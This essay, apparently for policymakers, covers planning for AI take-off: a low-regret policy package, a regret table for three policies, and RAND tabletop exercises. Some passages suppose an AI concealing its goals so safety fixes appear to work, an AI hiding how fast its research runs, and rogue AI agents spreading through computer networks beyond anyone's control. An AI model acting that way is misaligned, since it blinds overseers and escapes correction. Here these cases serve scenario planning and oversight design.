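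The most informative signs of a take-off are mostly inside the companies. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models are on a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off, the leading company keeps its best model for internal use and releases an open one that is already five months out of date. In GO-Science's Take-Off, the leading AI conceals its goals so well that incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. An official in that scenario could read honest safety reports every month and find little to worry about, so a lack of incidents is not strong evidence against a take-off.

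### Measures for more than one future

In robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, where planners would usually design one for the likeliest future. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, change it, and run it again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for drought. Nobody has a comparable model of AI and its effects, so officials have to do something similar by hand with a few written scenarios, which GO-Science calls stress testing. They ask where the plan fails in each scenario and who loses, and note which actions come up in more than one scenario.

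In 2026, the Institute for Progress proposed a package of such measures in response to the July call by AI company employees for ways to "pace" automated research. Under its five criteria, a measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers never arrive. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

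The third criterion makes the package low-regret, meaning that a government would have little reason to regret adopting it if the feared future never came. The package's 23 measures include a law requiring openness about automated research, at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, prizes for technology that could verify an AI agreement, and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

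The institute also explains how a government could limit automated research later. Officials would specify in advance which research activities are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The institute thinks such thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise, because someone who believes AI will never reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to it.

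Whether a measure is low-regret depends on which futures its supporters considered. The institute mainly asks what happens if automated research is less dangerous than people fear. Seven of its measures, such as stricter controls on chip exports and more electricity for data centres, would extend America's lead over China. The institute argues that a lead would give Washington time and leverage. But in a future where the two countries need a verified agreement, stricter controls could make Beijing less willing to sign, and new data centres would make any later race faster. Scoring global cooperation, as GO-Science does, would prompt an official to check for this.

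### Three policies in three futures

In this example, a government compares three policies using invented scores from 0 to 100 for how well things turn out. "Prepare" means the openness law, verification research and better defences. "Cap now" immediately limits the computing power that companies use to automate AI research. "Prepare with a trigger" adds a cap to "Prepare" that takes effect only if research passes an agreed speed. The figures in brackets show regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in that future.

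| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 88 (0) | 80 (0) | 20 (40) | 40 |
| Cap now | 60 (28) | 55 (25) | 60 (0) | 28 |
| Prepare with a trigger | 86 (2) | 75 (5) | 50 (10) | 10 |

"Prepare" is the best policy in two of the three futures but very poor in the third, which is the main weakness of low-regret policy. Such measures often have few downsides because they change little, and that may not be enough to stop a take-off. In GO-Science's version of a take-off, the operators do not know that their AI has goals of its own, so a law requiring them to disclose what they know would not reveal the danger.

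An official can choose a policy without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Adding the trigger reduces the largest regret to 10, so an official who wants to avoid a serious mistake in any scenario would choose that option. One who cares only about the worst possible result would choose "cap now", which never scores below 55.

If she assigned probabilities to the three futures, she could compare the options' average scores. "Prepare with a trigger" has the highest average when the chance of a take-off is between about 10% and 70%, if she splits the remaining chance equally between the other two futures. She therefore does not have to settle whether the chance of a take-off is 20% or 50%, which many arguments about AI fail to do.

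Finding where a plan fails is more useful than finding which plan scores best. The trigger scores 50 in a take-off only if the warning comes in time. If a company reports late, or its AI hides how fast the work is going, the score might fall to 25. The trigger's largest regret would then be 35, worse than that of "cap now", and it would no longer have the best average score at any probability of a take-off. "Prepare" would score best below about 40%, and "cap now" above it. An official who favours a trigger should therefore first fund outside measurement of how fast the companies' research is going, or accept an earlier cap.

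### Two hours on the National Security Council

Officials can also test their plans by acting them out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise at RAND called Robot Insurgency, which has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players act as members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the President. An expert briefs them on a huge cyberattack that the government cannot trace, and they discuss what to recommend. The exercise then jumps ahead about a week, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons, and the players have to advise the President again.

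In four runs with different players, the preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They wanted one response if it was China and an incompatible one if it was terrorists or a rogue AI. They asked for secure communications, backup systems and ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, which many thought would need help from the companies. They also wanted a plan, written before any crisis, for finding and shutting down infected machines. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

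Like Britain's influenza exercise, RAND's starts after prevention has failed. RAND's team chose this approach because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises. Players may therefore leave with a long list of things to buy for the emergency and few ideas about how to avoid it. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, comes closer to starting before the crisis, since its players act as governments and companies while the technology is still developing. Avin (2024), who helped create the game, argues that role-play can be more useful than individual experts' predictions, which suffer from bias and partial perspectives. He adds that the exercises have to be realistic and draw on data.

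RAND uses many scenarios, which makes it less likely that one story will spread through the government. By October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team, it had run nine scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per session, that is about 700 seats. A player who came once saw only one of the nine scenarios. In a later exercise about an AI-designed virus, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, *Infinite Potential*) ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants, some of them senior officials. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the total number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

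Organisers can still steer attention towards one end of the range. In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day session on AI scenarios. The resulting CIGI report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to deal with the most challenging scenarios immediately, though it calls its findings preliminary. The organisers may be right about the danger, but readers who follow their advice will spend most of their time on the worst scenarios.

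RAND's published evaluation relies mainly on notes of what players said. Smith and colleagues use the notes to identify which issues players tried to understand, which capabilities they wanted, and which plans they thought someone should write. They leave the search for patterns across many runs to later work. None of this shows whether officials acted differently afterwards, or whether spending two hours fighting a rogue AI in a game led them to think one likelier than the evidence justified.

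The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offered a chance to find out, because it raised some of the same problems, including how to tell who was responsible. RAND could ask former players what they did that month, what they had changed in their agencies before it, and how likely they now think each of the nine crises is. It would need to compare their answers with those of officials who had signed up but not yet played, since people who volunteer for a game about AGI crises are probably already worried about AI.
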